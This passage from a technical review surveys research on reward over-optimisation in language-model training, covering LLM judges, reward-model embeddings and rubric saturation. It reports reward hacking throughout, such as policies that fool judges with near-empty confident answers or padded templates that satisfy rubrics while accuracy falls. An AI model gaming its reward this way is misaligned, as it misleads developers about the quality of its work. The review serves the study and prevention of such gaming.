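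The researchers tried adding judges, averaging the log-probabilities from the policy itself and three frozen models from other developers. The reward rose more smoothly, but accuracy eventually collapsed as before, because the policy found a style of wrong solution that most of the judges accepted.

### True answers on a few prompts

Showing the judge the true answer on a small share of the training problems prevented the collapse. The judge still answered the same question, but on those problems it could compare the policy's answer with the correct one. Accuracy stayed stable when 10% of prompts included the true answer and declined only slightly when 1% did.

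Rentschler and Roberts suggest that these prompts anchor the judge's idea of correctness. The logarithm in the reward may also help explain why so few are enough. Suppose that late in training the judge gives "yes" a probability of 99% for an empty but confident solution and 95% for a careful, correct one. The empty solution's reward is then higher by log(0.99/0.95), or about 0.04. A judge that has the true answer might give 99% to the correct solution and 0.1% to the wrong one, which puts the correct solution ahead by 6.9. That one prompt would outweigh 99 ordinary ones, whose differences total 4.1. If the policy uses the same style on every problem, a heavy penalty on a few problems could discourage that style everywhere. The paper did not test this explanation, and all its evidence on collapse comes from one policy and one dataset.

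*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run in which the judge kept rewarding near-empty answers even though it had a reference answer for every problem. The researchers trained replacement judges on 160,000 ordinary examples and 20,000 answers that were cut off after the first sentence and labelled "no". The new judges accepted almost no near-empty answers and were no less accurate on ordinary ones.

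### A judge checked throughout training

Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, measured what the earlier experiments had left out, the judge's ability to separate right from wrong answers written by the policy in training. Their judge is a 27-billion-parameter language model with an extra output layer that gives a probability for each possible verdict. They averaged its verdicts over both orders of the options "correct" and "incorrect", then adjusted the resulting probability p with

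r = σ(a · log(p/(1 − p)) + b).

The parameters a and b were fitted to 1,024 labelled answers from other models and then kept fixed. The policy, Qwen3 1.7B, wrote eight answers to each of 32 mathematics problems at each of 100 steps, giving 25,600 answers per run. A program checked every answer against the correct one, but the policy never received the results.

The table compares this judge with an ordinary one, built on the same language model, that used next-token probabilities. Calibration error is the average gap between the judge's probability and the share of correct answers, computed across ten probability ranges. Each judge rated answers from the policy trained on its own scores, so the two columns cover different answers.

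| Measure | Calibrated judge | Ordinary judge |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.956 | 0.943 |
| Calibration error | 0.074 | 0.141 |
| Average reward minus accuracy, over the run | −0.04 to −0.06 | −0.09 to −0.13 |
| Only correct answer in a group of eight ranked first | 59.3% | 52.3% |
| Policy's accuracy on the MATH500 test after training | 76.8% | 75.5% |

The policy's accuracy on MATH500 started at 72.2% and rose to 76.9% when the rewards were based on the true answers. Random rewards raised it only to 72.8%, so most of the improvement came from the judges' ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

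The gap between the calibrated judge's average reward and the policy's accuracy stayed nearly constant for all 100 steps, whereas reward and accuracy moved in opposite directions in the collapse that Rentschler and Roberts observed. But a steady gap is limited evidence that the judge can still tell right answers from wrong ones, since a judge that gave every answer the policy's current average accuracy would have no gap. The AUROC measures this ability, but Agnihotri and Kapoor report one figure for the whole run, so a decline towards the end could have gone unnoticed.

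An AUROC computed over many problems can also overstate how useful a judge is for training. Suppose a policy always solves the easy half of its problems and never solves the hard half. A judge that recognises only a problem's difficulty would have a perfect AUROC, but it would give GRPO no training signal because it would not separate answers to the same problem. In these runs, 57% of groups contained only correct answers or only wrong ones. The calibrated judge's better ranking could therefore help in fewer than half the groups, which may be why its 1.3-point lead in the policy's final accuracy was within the noise. The 59.3% in the table is more informative for training than the AUROC, and it shows the judge often missed the only correct answer in a group.

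The adjustment with a and b does not change the ranking, so the calibrated judge's higher AUROC must come from the extra output layer and its training.

Calibration was worse on hard problems. When the researchers trained on 1,758 problems that the original policy solved at most three times in eight, the judge gave answers an average probability of 0.28 of being correct, but only 17% were. Its AUROC was still 0.89, and it accepted 9–10% of wrong answers throughout the 50 steps. Agnihotri and Kapoor propose refitting a and b on about a hundred labelled hard answers, but have not tested this.

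These experiments do not show that calibration prevents a late collapse. The ordinary judge did not collapse either, and the policy trained on the calibrated judge was still improving when the run ended. The judge was about sixteen times the size of the policy, whereas in Rentschler and Roberts's main experiment the judge and policy were the same model. The results come from mathematics problems and one run with each reward.

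### Over-optimised answers as outliers

Many tasks have no true answers to compare with the reward. For these, Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, looked for signs of over-optimisation in a reward model's embeddings. Their reward model has an information bottleneck, a layer that makes it costly to keep details of an answer. Instead of a fixed embedding, the network produces a mean m(x) and a spread v(x) for answer x, and draws the embedding as

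s = m(x) + v(x) · ε,

where ε is random noise. A small network g then computes the score from s. Training maximises

log σ(g(s⁺) − g(s⁻)) − β(K⁺ + K⁻).

The first term comes from the usual Bradley–Terry loss. K⁺ and K⁻ measure how far each answer's distribution of embeddings is from a standard normal distribution. If every answer had that same distribution, the embedding would contain no information about the answer. Each detail the embedding keeps therefore adds to the loss, so training favours details that help predict people's preferences.

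In these embeddings, over-optimised answers lay far from the answers the policy wrote before reinforcement learning. The researchers grouped the new answers into clusters and measured each cluster's distance from the nearest old answer. In a run with an ordinary reward model, this measure jumped between steps 600 and 700 and stayed high.

The extended version, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, uses the Mahalanobis distance,

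D = √((s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ)),

where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the old answers' embeddings. It measures distance relative to how much the old answers varied in each direction. Suppose they had a standard deviation of 2 in one direction and 0.1 in another, independently. A new answer 2 units away in the first direction has a distance of 1, but one only 0.5 units away in the second has a distance of 5. If the old embeddings follow a bell curve, only 1% of them lie further away than about 3 in this two-dimensional example. The method flags any new answer beyond the 1% limit, and the share of flagged answers serves as a warning during training.

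The evidence covers four language models and fifteen datasets, but it relies on GPT-4 to identify over-optimised answers by known symptoms such as excessive caution, repetition and straying from the request. A fluent answer with a subtle error has none of these symptoms, so the experiments don't show that the method would flag it. Distance also measures how unfamiliar an answer is, so a policy that had learned to solve new kinds of problem might trigger the same warning. The method needs the bottleneck, because outliers in an ordinary reward model's embeddings did not reliably match over-optimised answers.

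The distance D(x) can also serve as a penalty if the policy is trained on r(x) − γD(x), where γ sets the penalty's strength. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred a Llama 2 7B policy trained with the bottleneck and this penalty over policies trained in other ways. Each entry gives the percentages of wins, ties and losses.

| Opponent's reward | Helpfulness prompts | Harmlessness prompts |
|---|---|---|
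| Ordinary reward model | 59.8 / 29.3 / 10.9 | 65.8 / 27.8 / 6.4 |
| Ordinary reward model, KL penalty | 66.3 / 24.1 / 9.6 | 42.8 / 41.1 / 16.1 |
| Ensemble, lowest score counts | 45.5 / 37.8 / 16.7 | 51.3 / 33.8 / 14.9 |
| Bottleneck only | 28.2 / 47.6 / 24.2 | 39.2 / 44.5 / 16.3 |
| Bottleneck, KL penalty | 57.0 / 30.0 / 13.0 | 30.0 / 45.8 / 24.2 |

The bottleneck accounted for most of the improvement on helpfulness. Adding the distance penalty helped only slightly there but made more difference on harmlessness.

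The bottleneck removes details that rarely affected people's choices in the training data, and some of those details may matter later. These comparisons do not measure that risk. If the numbers in the training data were nearly always right, keeping them would do little to help a reward model predict people's choices. A model that dropped them would then miss a wrong number, much as COMET did.

### A reward model that receives the policy's hidden states

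A different approach updates the reward model along with the policy. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a version called R2M. The reward model receives the text of an answer and the policy's hidden states, which are the activations in the policy's last layer as it processes that answer. An attention layer extracts the relevant information from these states and produces a second embedding. The reward model then scores the answer using a weighted average of this embedding and its usual one, and the weight shifts towards the new embedding during training.

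After each policy update, R2M also trains the attention layer and the final scoring layer. It takes the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt, treats the higher-scoring one as better, and applies the usual comparison loss. The rest of the reward model stays frozen, so the updates take little compute, and nobody has to label new answers.

The next table shows the results with RLOO, an algorithm that compares each answer's score with the average of the others in its group. The chat column gives the length-corrected win rate of a Llama 3 8B policy on AlpacaEval 2, and the other column gives the win rate of a smaller policy's summaries.

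| Reward model | Chat | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 28.4% | 75.3% |
| Frozen, after more training on labelled pairs | 30.5% | 67.3% |
| Only the final layer updated | 31.0% | 66.9% |
| Hidden states added, no updates | 24.4% | 50.6% |
| R2M | 34.5% | 81.6% |

The reward model also became more accurate on a fixed test set. It originally ordered 72.3% of pairs correctly. Its accuracy fell to 69.2% when the researchers first added the Llama policy's hidden states, then rose to 78.6% by the end of training. Replacing the hidden states with random noise removed the benefit to the policy, so the hidden states contain useful information.

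It is less clear that R2M would stop a collapse like the one on GSM8K, because its new training pairs come from the reward model's own ranking. If a wrong answer already has the highest score, the update teaches the reward model to prefer it more strongly. Huang and colleagues give the same reason for the limited gains from updating only the final layer. The improvement on the test set shows that the labels were good enough on average in these runs, but the researchers did not measure accuracy on the policy's answers late in training.

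R2M also includes a term meant to keep scores apart, because the reward model often gives nearly equal scores late in training, when the answers have become alike. Huang and colleagues standardise the scores in each group, convert them to probabilities p and train the reward model to reduce the entropy −Σp log p. As in GRPO, standardising removes the size of the gaps, so the term favours groups in which one answer stands out, however small the original score differences are. The researchers argue that differences caused by noise cancel out on average, but did not test whether the reward model became worse at giving equal scores to equally good answers. Removing the term lowered the chat result from 34.5% to 32.3%.

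### Choosing among the remedies

These remedies differ most in whether they add new information about which answers are good, and a KL penalty adds none. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold score depended on the divergence reached, regardless of the penalty, so the penalty worked like stopping training early. The penalty can also prevent useful changes. In the comparison on Llama 2, adding a KL penalty to the ordinary reward model made the policy do better against the bottleneck method on harmlessness but worse on helpfulness.

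Ensembles add information only where their members make different mistakes. They did better than a single ordinary reward model in Miao and colleagues' chat experiments, but failed on GSM8K, where the judges shared a weakness. Miao and colleagues also combined the two approaches in an ensemble of bottleneck models. GPT-4 preferred the policy trained with this ensemble on 48.7% of helpfulness prompts, and the policy trained with an ordinary ensemble on 15.6%.

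Fresh labels address the cause more directly because they cover the policy's current answers. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit of splitting reinforcement learning into k equal stages and training a new proxy before each one. If α and β stay constant and the stages' distances sum to the total distance d, the final gold score rises by βd log k. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gold score under a single proxy peaks at 1.36 and falls back to zero at a distance of 7.4, while using four proxies in turn would raise it to 5.1 at the same distance. They did not test those assumptions, and the estimate must fail for very short stages.

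More labels on the original policy's answers are worth less. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved for a simplified model that the gain in true reward is at most

σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the standard deviation of the true rewards, K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all responses that suit a given prompt. If p is 1, increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises the limit from 3.8 to 5.2 standard deviations, provided that K also rises from about 7 to 13. A larger K would not raise it further. Beyond that point, a looser KL limit only gives the policy more room to exploit errors.

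Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. With the smallest proxy and noise-free labels, a curve in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold score, and a curve in log M explained 99.0%. The experiment therefore barely distinguishes the two, but under either curve each further gain takes many times more data. All the comparisons used answers from the original policy, and the proof assumes that developers choose the pairs without knowing which answers score well, so the result does not limit how much labels on the current policy's answers could help.

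Where true answers exist, supplying them for a few prompts is the easiest remedy, and the only one here that researchers have shown to prevent the collapse under an LLM judge. True answers are harder to obtain for essays or advice. A developer could instead ask people to check a small sample of the current policy's answers, but none of these experiments tested whether 1% would still be enough when the labels are less certain than they are for arithmetic.

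## Rubrics that every answer comes to satisfy

A rubric can stop guiding a policy even if the judge applies it without error. As the policy improves, more of its answers meet each criterion. Once every answer meets a criterion, that criterion is saturated and no longer distinguishes between answers. When all the criteria are saturated, the answers may still differ in quality, but only in ways the rubric doesn't list.

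Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, describe a simple way to turn a rubric into a reward. Each prompt x has its own criteria cᵢ with weights wᵢ. A judge checks an answer y against each criterion, and V is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. The reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

r(x, y) = Σ wᵢ V(x, y, cᵢ) / Σ wᵢ.

The table applies this formula to four invented answers to a question about a patient's symptoms and lists the advantages GRPO would compute from the rewards.

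| Criterion | Weight | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the correct diagnosis | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Calls it an emergency | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Mentions the usual treatment | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reward | | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| Advantage | | 1.39 | 0.28 | −0.28 | −1.39 |

Every answer mentions the treatment, so the treatment criterion adds the same amount to all four rewards and cancels when GRPO subtracts the group's average. Without this criterion, the rewards would be 1, 0.6, 0.4 and 0, but the advantages would be the same. Suppose that after more training all four answers also name the diagnosis and call it an emergency. Every reward is then 1, so the policy learns nothing from this prompt, even if only one answer says the patient needs an urgent scan.

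In *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (February 2026), Sheng, Ma and colleagues warned that criteria can become saturated, meaning that every answer satisfies them. Their policy writes criteria for its own reasoning on problems with known answers. A criterion counts towards the reward only if its verdicts vary between attempts and correlate above 0.2 with getting the right answer. The policy also earns a reward for the share of its criteria that pass both tests, which encourages it to replace saturated ones. The correlation test needs known answers, so it cannot be used for essays or most medical advice.

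### Errors among the best answers

Zhang and colleagues explain mathematically why a reward must distinguish good answers from even better ones. The best policy under a KL penalty weights each answer's original probability by e^(r(x, y)/β), where β is the strength of the penalty, so probability concentrates on the highest-scoring answers as β falls.

Let an answer's true quality be its rank among the original policy's answers, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. Suppose the reward u is also spread evenly from 0 to 1, and let f⁻¹(u) be the true quality of an answer with reward u. The theorem states that the trained policy's average true quality is

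∫₀¹ f⁻¹(u) e^(u/β) du / (β(e^(1/β) − 1)).

The KL divergence depends only on β, so rewards with different errors can be compared at the same distance from the original policy. The factor e^(u/β) makes errors among high-reward answers do much more harm. At β = 0.2, an answer with a reward of 1 has 148 times the weight of one with a reward of 0.

The next table evaluates the formula for four kinds of reward. The original policy's average quality is 0.5.

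| Reward | KL 0.15 | KL 0.65 | KL 2.0 | KL 2.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks every answer correctly | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Reverses the order of the worse half | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Reverses the order of the better half | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Ranks only the best tenth correctly, reverses the rest | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

Reward errors on the better half of answers produce the rise and fall typical of over-optimisation, while errors on the worse half hardly matter. A reward that is accurate only on the best tenth does slight harm early on but eventually leads to an excellent policy.

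A saturated rubric gives the best answers the same score. The theorem assumes evenly spread rewards, so it does not cover ties, but the same reasoning applies. If the better half of the answers all tied, average quality would rise to 0.75 and stay there, because the reward would not favor one top answer over another. Saturation alone does not make quality fall again, as it does when the rubric ranks the best answers in the wrong order.

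### Refining a rubric on better answers

The original policy rarely writes excellent answers, so Zhang and colleagues took examples from stronger models. GPT-4.1 first wrote a rubric from the prompt alone. It then compared two answers and revised the rubric based on what distinguished them. In one medical case, two answers tied until GPT-4.1 added a criterion requiring urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, which only one answer met.

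The "good" answers came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and the "great" ones from Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the diverse version, the researchers collected 16 answers per prompt from various strong models. When they used several pairs, they scored all the candidates with the current rubric in each round and compared the top two. They then trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO on each set of rubrics. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 preferred the trained policy's answers to those of Qwen3-8B, a stronger version of the same model.

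| Rubric | General prompts | LMArena prompts | Health | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written from the prompt alone | 31.3% | 29.7% | 21.7% | 37.2% |
| Refined on one good pair | 33.5% | 32.8% | 22.4% | 39.1% |
| Refined on one great pair | 36.8% | 33.1% | 26.5% | 42.2% |
| Refined on four great pairs | 38.7% | 34.7% | 31.4% | 48.9% |
| Refined on four great and diverse pairs | 39.7% | 35.1% | 34.4% | 49.6% |

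Better examples helped, as did more of them, and diversity added between 0.4 and 3 points. GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics and judged the results, so the win rates may partly reflect its preferences. On HealthBench, which uses experts' criteria, the score rose from 0.300 with the initial rubric to 0.351 with the diverse one, though a single good pair lowered the score slightly.

One great pair improved the rubric's accuracy mainly on strong answers, as the theorem would suggest. With ties counted as errors, the share of pairs that the rubric ordered correctly rose from 40.3% to 45.8% for answers by Qwen3-8B, but only from 66.2% to 66.7% for answers by the weaker base model. Four great pairs raised accuracy on the strong answers to 49.2%. The diverse pairs reached only 47.9% but produced the best policies, so accuracy on strong answers does not explain the whole gain.

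In longer runs on health and finance prompts, policies trained on the initial rubric, or on one refined with a single pair, improved early and then declined rapidly. The diverse rubrics delayed the decline but did not prevent it. GPT-4.1 made all its revisions before training began, so the policy could still reach a point where every answer satisfied the revised rubrics.

### Did the rubric fail, or did the answers become alike?

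Revising the rubric during training does not necessarily prevent saturation either. In *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested an existing method, EvoLM, in which one model alternates every 50 steps between answering prompts and learning to write rubrics. On 100 fixed prompts, the share of groups with identical rewards was 27–32% up to step 800 and 44% at step 1,000. The average score on five benchmarks rose only from 60.8 to 61.0 between steps 500 and 1,000. Some of the late increase in ties may have come from malformed rubrics, because the share of rubrics that a program could read fell from 95% to 82% over the last 200 steps.

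Identical rewards can mean that the rubric misses real differences or that there are few differences to find. Chen and colleagues' method, RACE, tries to tell these cases apart. It first checks whether a group's rewards have a standard deviation of at most 0.03 or a tie rate of at least 70%. If either is true, it measures how varied the eight answers are:

- Trigram diversity is the number of different three-word sequences in the answers divided by the total number of such sequences.
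- Embedding diversity is the average cosine distance between the answers' embeddings, taken over all pairs.

| Rewards | Answers | Conclusion | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread out | Any | The rubric is informative | Train the policy on the group |
| Nearly equal | Low on both measures of diversity | The answers have become alike | Discard the group |
| Nearly equal | Varied on at least one measure | The rubric has failed | Save the highest- and lowest-scoring answers for training the rubric writer |

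The reward cut-offs adjust during training to set aside about 20% of groups. Policy training continues until the share of groups with high, nearly equal rewards, measured as a moving average, reaches an adjustable limit that starts at 40%. The model then practises writing rubrics until it stops improving.

During training, the model writes eight rubrics for each saved pair of answers, and a judge scores both answers with each rubric. A rubric earns more reward the further ahead it places the answer that scored higher under the old rubric, and loses reward if it reverses the order. It earns the maximum once the gap reaches the old gap or 0.05, whichever is larger. The old rubric therefore determines which answer should win, even though RACE has just classified that rubric as failed. If the old rubric ranked the answers in the wrong order, the model learns to write rubrics that repeat the mistake.

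The diversity test has weaknesses too. Eight identical copies of an answer with no repeated trigrams have a trigram diversity of 1/8, or 0.125. This is above the paper's listed cut-off of 0.05, so the test would treat the copies as varied and attribute their tied scores to the rubric. Eight answers could fall below the cut-off only if they also repeated trigrams internally. Varied answers can also be equally good, as when a question asks for the name of any Wimbledon winner. Those answers should tie, but RACE would train the rubric writer to separate them.

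RACE nevertheless did better than EvoLM. The next table compares how Qwen3-8B policies scored after 500 policy updates on eight benchmarks, mostly of reasoning, mathematics, programming and knowledge. It also shows how accurately each source of reward ranked the answers in RewardBench 2 when a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, was the judge for every rubric.

| Source of reward | Average over eight benchmarks | RewardBench 2 |
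|---|---|---|
| Rubrics by GPT-4.1 | 71.0 | 36.6 |
| Rubrics by Qwen3-8B, without training | 70.1 | 26.2 |
| EvoLM | 71.3 | 46.0 |
| RACE | 73.0 | 49.2 |
| Skywork V2 reward model, no rubric | 63.5 | 86.4 |

The reward model ranked the fixed answers in RewardBench 2 far better than any rubric did, yet training with it produced the worst policy. In this case, accuracy on a fixed benchmark was a poor guide to how useful an evaluator is in training.

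Under RACE, the share of groups with identical rewards stayed between 22% and 29% throughout training, with no upward trend. This suggests an improvement over EvoLM's 44% after the same number of policy updates, although the two figures come from different prompts. Nearly all the remaining ties were between high-scoring answers, with every answer scoring at least 0.8 in 95.5% of the tied groups. The average spread of rewards within groups still shrank from 0.073 to 0.064, so RACE slowed the loss of information but did not stop it.

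It is less certain which part of RACE helped. Replacing its flexible phases with fixed ones lowered the benchmark average from 73.0 to 71.3. But with every component in place, either shortening the phases' target length or aiming to set aside 10% of groups instead of 20% lowered it almost as much, to 71.4. RACE's lead over EvoLM is about as large as the drop from changing either setting.

### Replacing only the saturated criteria

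In *RARE*, Tian, Xu and colleagues (2026) look for saturation in individual criteria so they can intervene before a whole rubric stops working. They replace a criterion only when all eight answers to a prompt have earned full marks on it. GPT-5.4 compares the answers and writes up to three replacements, each worth as many points as the original. The judge scores the same eight answers on the new criteria, and the policy learns from the revised totals. All other criteria and their scores stay the same.

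Criteria that every answer fails also stay in the rubric, even though they cancel out in the same way when answers are compared. They may describe something the policy hasn't learned yet, and each will distinguish between answers as soon as one answer passes it.

The main experiments trained Qwen3-4B to write scripts for animated and live-action videos. In one example, all eight scripts included every element the user requested, so the coverage criterion was saturated. GPT-5.4 replaced it with a criterion for whether the ending explained the earlier clues. One script's ending did, and that script kept full marks. Another scored zero because its ghost turned out to stand for the fear of failure, which left the supernatural events unexplained.

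Tian and colleagues compared replacements that rewarded a desired quality with replacements that penalised a flaw in the current scripts. GPT-5.4 scored the final scripts on twelve measures that stayed fixed throughout training. The table's third column shows how often the replacements produced different scores for the same eight scripts. The last column shows how many of the criteria that initially left room for improvement were saturated when the prompt came up again in the second half of training.

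| Replacement criteria | Average script score | Score differences restored | Saturated again |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.98 | – | – |
| Desired qualities | 73.96 | 67.5% | 34.1% |
| Both kinds | 74.63 | 76.4% | 36.3% |
| Observed flaws | 75.80 | 78.2% | 24.5% |

Criteria aimed at flaws gave the largest gain, 3.82 points. Tian and colleagues argue that such a criterion directs the policy to a specific defect but lets it choose the remedy, which suits tasks with many good answers. Another, simpler reason is that a script in which GPT-5.4 has just identified a flaw should lose marks, whereas all eight scripts may already have a desired quality. When an update contained both kinds of criterion, scores on the flaw criteria had 19% more variance than scores on the quality criteria for the same scripts.

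More variance does not prove that the better scripts scored higher, so as an independent check, five doctoral students compared 60 pairs of final scripts without knowing which method had produced them. The majority preferred the script from the policy trained with flaw criteria in 38 pairs and the one from the policy trained with fixed rubrics in 13, with no clear preference in the other nine.

Selecting criteria by variance alone did not work in this setting. Tian and colleagues adapted an earlier method that keeps adding criteria and retains those whose scores vary most, but it averaged 70.37, below the fixed rubrics.

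The share of original criteria on which all eight answers had at some point earned full marks rose throughout training, and rose faster later on. The replacement criteria also became worse at telling answers apart. When the researchers sampled new answers for 940 earlier replacements, these criteria distinguished between the answers in 52.6% of cases halfway through training and 43.0% at the end.

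The same test shows that eight scripts can make a criterion look more saturated than it is. All eight had earned full marks on the old criteria when GPT-5.4 replaced them. Halfway through training, all eight fresh scripts earned full marks on those criteria in only 56.0% of cases, so many of the discarded criteria could still have exposed faults. The policy did not start neglecting them, however, as the share of scripts with full marks on the old criteria rose from 86.6% to 90.4% by the end of training.

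### Weighting criteria by how well they discriminate

Another approach keeps the criteria and changes how the reward combines them. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, borrow a model from educational testing, where some questions reveal more about a student's ability than others. Each answer has an unknown quality z, and the probability that it meets criterion j is

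Pⱼ = Φ(aⱼ(z − bⱼ)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The difficulty bⱼ is the quality at which half of answers pass. The discrimination aⱼ describes how sharply the chance of passing rises with quality. A network predicts both numbers from the text of the prompt and criterion, and keeps learning from new verdicts as the policy changes.

The reward is the value of z that best explains an answer's verdicts, with a penalty for extreme values. It maximises

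Σⱼ [Vⱼ log Pⱼ + (1 − Vⱼ) log(1 − Pⱼ)] − z²/(2σ²),

where Vⱼ is the verdict and σ² is the variance that the model assumes for quality.

Suppose two criteria carry equal points and have a difficulty of 0, but the first has a discrimination of 2 and the second 0.5. An answer that meets only the first criterion and one that meets only the second both get half the points. With σ² = 1, the model gives the first answer a quality of 0.36 and the second −0.36. Difficulty can also separate answers with equal points, since meeting one hard criterion may earn a higher quality than meeting one easy one.

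Yazdani and colleagues found that every answer in a group received the same verdict on 52–81% of criteria, depending on the policy and dataset. Their reward reduced the number of tied pairs by 2–58%. Averaged over four datasets, a Qwen3.5-4B policy trained on this reward met 1.7 percentage points more criteria than one trained on ordinary rubric points. There was almost no difference for Qwen3.5-2B (−0.2 points) or Llama 3.1 8B (0.1 points). The model of difficulty may matter more than the discrimination weights. When the researchers gave every criterion the same discrimination, the AUROC for predicting a missing verdict fell only from 0.795 to 0.794.

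The method also needs fewer checks, because the model can predict which criteria will reveal most about the current answers. A policy trained with only half of the criteria checked scored within 0.1 points of one trained on ordinary points with all of them checked. But the method cannot help once every answer meets every criterion, since identical verdicts lead to identical estimates of quality. It also assumes that one underlying quality drives every criterion, which is doubtful for rubrics that reward both thoroughness and brevity.

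### When satisfied criteria hide falling quality

Answers can score high on a rubric without being good. The judge may mark criteria as met when they are not, or the answers may meet every criterion and still get worse in ways the rubric does not measure. Writing harder criteria may not solve either problem.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger, independent judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the model's answers to new medical questions. The training judge's score rose to 72%, while the independent judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined. For science questions, the independent judge's score fell from 67.5% to about 46%.

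Claude's scores fell while GPT-4o-mini's rose, which constant strictness would not explain even if Claude is a stricter judge. By step 600, GPT-4o-mini accepted 87.7% of the medical criteria and Claude only 48.7%. The policy's science answers had become long templates of headings and placeholder lists.

A method that replaces saturated criteria will discard a requirement the policy has not met if the judge wrongly gives every answer full marks. Neither RACE nor RARE uses a second judge to confirm that a criterion is satisfied.

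Yang and colleagues' remedy removes a random 30% or 50% of the criteria from the reward at each step, without adding new ones. The selection is the same for all answers to a prompt. A trick that satisfies one criterion then adds nothing to the reward whenever that criterion is removed. The table gives average results over steps 400–600. A criterion counts as wrongly accepted if GPT-4o-mini accepted it and Claude rejected it.

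| Reward | Independent score, medicine | Independent score, science | Criteria wrongly accepted, medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| All criteria | 28.2% | 50.4% | 40.4% |
| 30% removed | 29.2% | 56.8% | 38.9% |
| 50% removed | 30.1% | 57.4% | 37.2% |
| More weight on criteria with varied verdicts | 27.0% | – | 42.2% |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. The independent science score fell 16.4 points from its peak with half the criteria removed, compared with 21.5 points with all of them. Removing similar criteria together worked better. If three criteria state the same requirement, removing each independently with a probability of 50% eliminates the requirement 12.5% of the time, while removing them as a block eliminates it half the time. Block removal raised the independent score by a further 0.8 points in medicine and 1.5 in science.

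The last row of the table suggests that favouring criteria that separate the current answers can be risky. The policy may be learning to exploit those criteria, since a trick that only some answers use also produces varied verdicts. Yazdani and colleagues found that the same weighting method, POW3R, beat ordinary rubric points by 0.9 percentage points. They used a stronger judge, GPT-5.5, but measured success with the same judge and kind of rubric as in training, so their comparison could easily miss exploitation. Each result rests on one training run, and Yang and colleagues used a simplified version of POW3R.

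A better judge solves only part of the problem. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. At regular checkpoints, they calculated the share of the training judge's newly accepted criteria that three frontier models all rejected. In medicine, this share rose from 39% to 65% with GPT-4o-mini but stayed at 15–21% with GPT-OSS-120B.

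Even with the stronger judge, the medical policy's answers became worse overall. The three frontier models preferred the trained policy to the original on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they did not. On a seven-point scale, completeness improved by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

The contents of the rubrics suggest why. Mahmoud and colleagues classified 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a type of formatting. Only 8.6% depended on avoiding errors or unwanted content. During training, the share of presence-based criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while its share of the others fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Its answers grew longer and contained more claims, including more false ones.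 These are correlations, and the researchers did not test the explanation by training a policy on a more balanced rubric.

### Whether new criteria solve the problem

New criteria can help when the rubric has left something out, but if every replacement requires another fact or section, they reward the policy for writing even longer answers. Criteria aimed at observed flaws address the imbalance more directly because they deduct marks for errors, contradictions or padding. RARE's results support this approach for scripts, where the flaw criteria improved all four broad categories of quality and people preferred the resulting scripts.

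That evidence does not yet cover factual accuracy. A judge can tell from a script alone that its ending ignores the clues, but it needs medical knowledge to notice a wrong dose. Mahmoud and colleagues propose adding negative criteria and updating rubrics during training, but have not tested either. Most of the benchmarks used for RACE have known answers, so its gains there don't rest only on a judge's opinion. However, those gains don't show whether long, open-ended answers became less accurate.

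New criteria also do not correct a judge that gives credit too easily. Many of the judges' mistakes in Mahmoud and colleagues' study were accepting an answer that met only part of a criterion, or crediting an answer with a claim it never made. A judge can make the same mistakes with a new criterion, just as some judges keep their verdict when a criterion is changed to its opposite. Before replacing a saturated criterion, a developer could have a stronger judge or a person check a few of the answers that earned full marks. If those answers do not meet the criterion, the developer should keep it and change the judge.

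## Models trained on their own ratings

In a self-rewarding loop, a language model writes answers, rates them, and learns from its own ratings, so each round of training changes both how it writes and how it rates. If the ratings of good and bad answers then move closer, the answers may have become more alike, or the model may have become worse at telling them apart. RACE tries to resolve the same ambiguity for rubrics, where the question involves only one changing model at a time.

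### How the loop works

Researchers introduced the loop in 2024. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, ran a version with Llama 3.1 8B. They first fine-tuned the model on 5,000 good answers and 1,871 examples of ratings with explanations. Each round then had four steps:

1. The model writes seven answers to each of 5,000 prompts.
2. The same model rates every answer out of five.
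3. The highest-rated answer to each prompt becomes the chosen one, y⁺, and the lowest-rated becomes the rejected one, y⁻.
4. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model on these pairs, and the result starts the next round.

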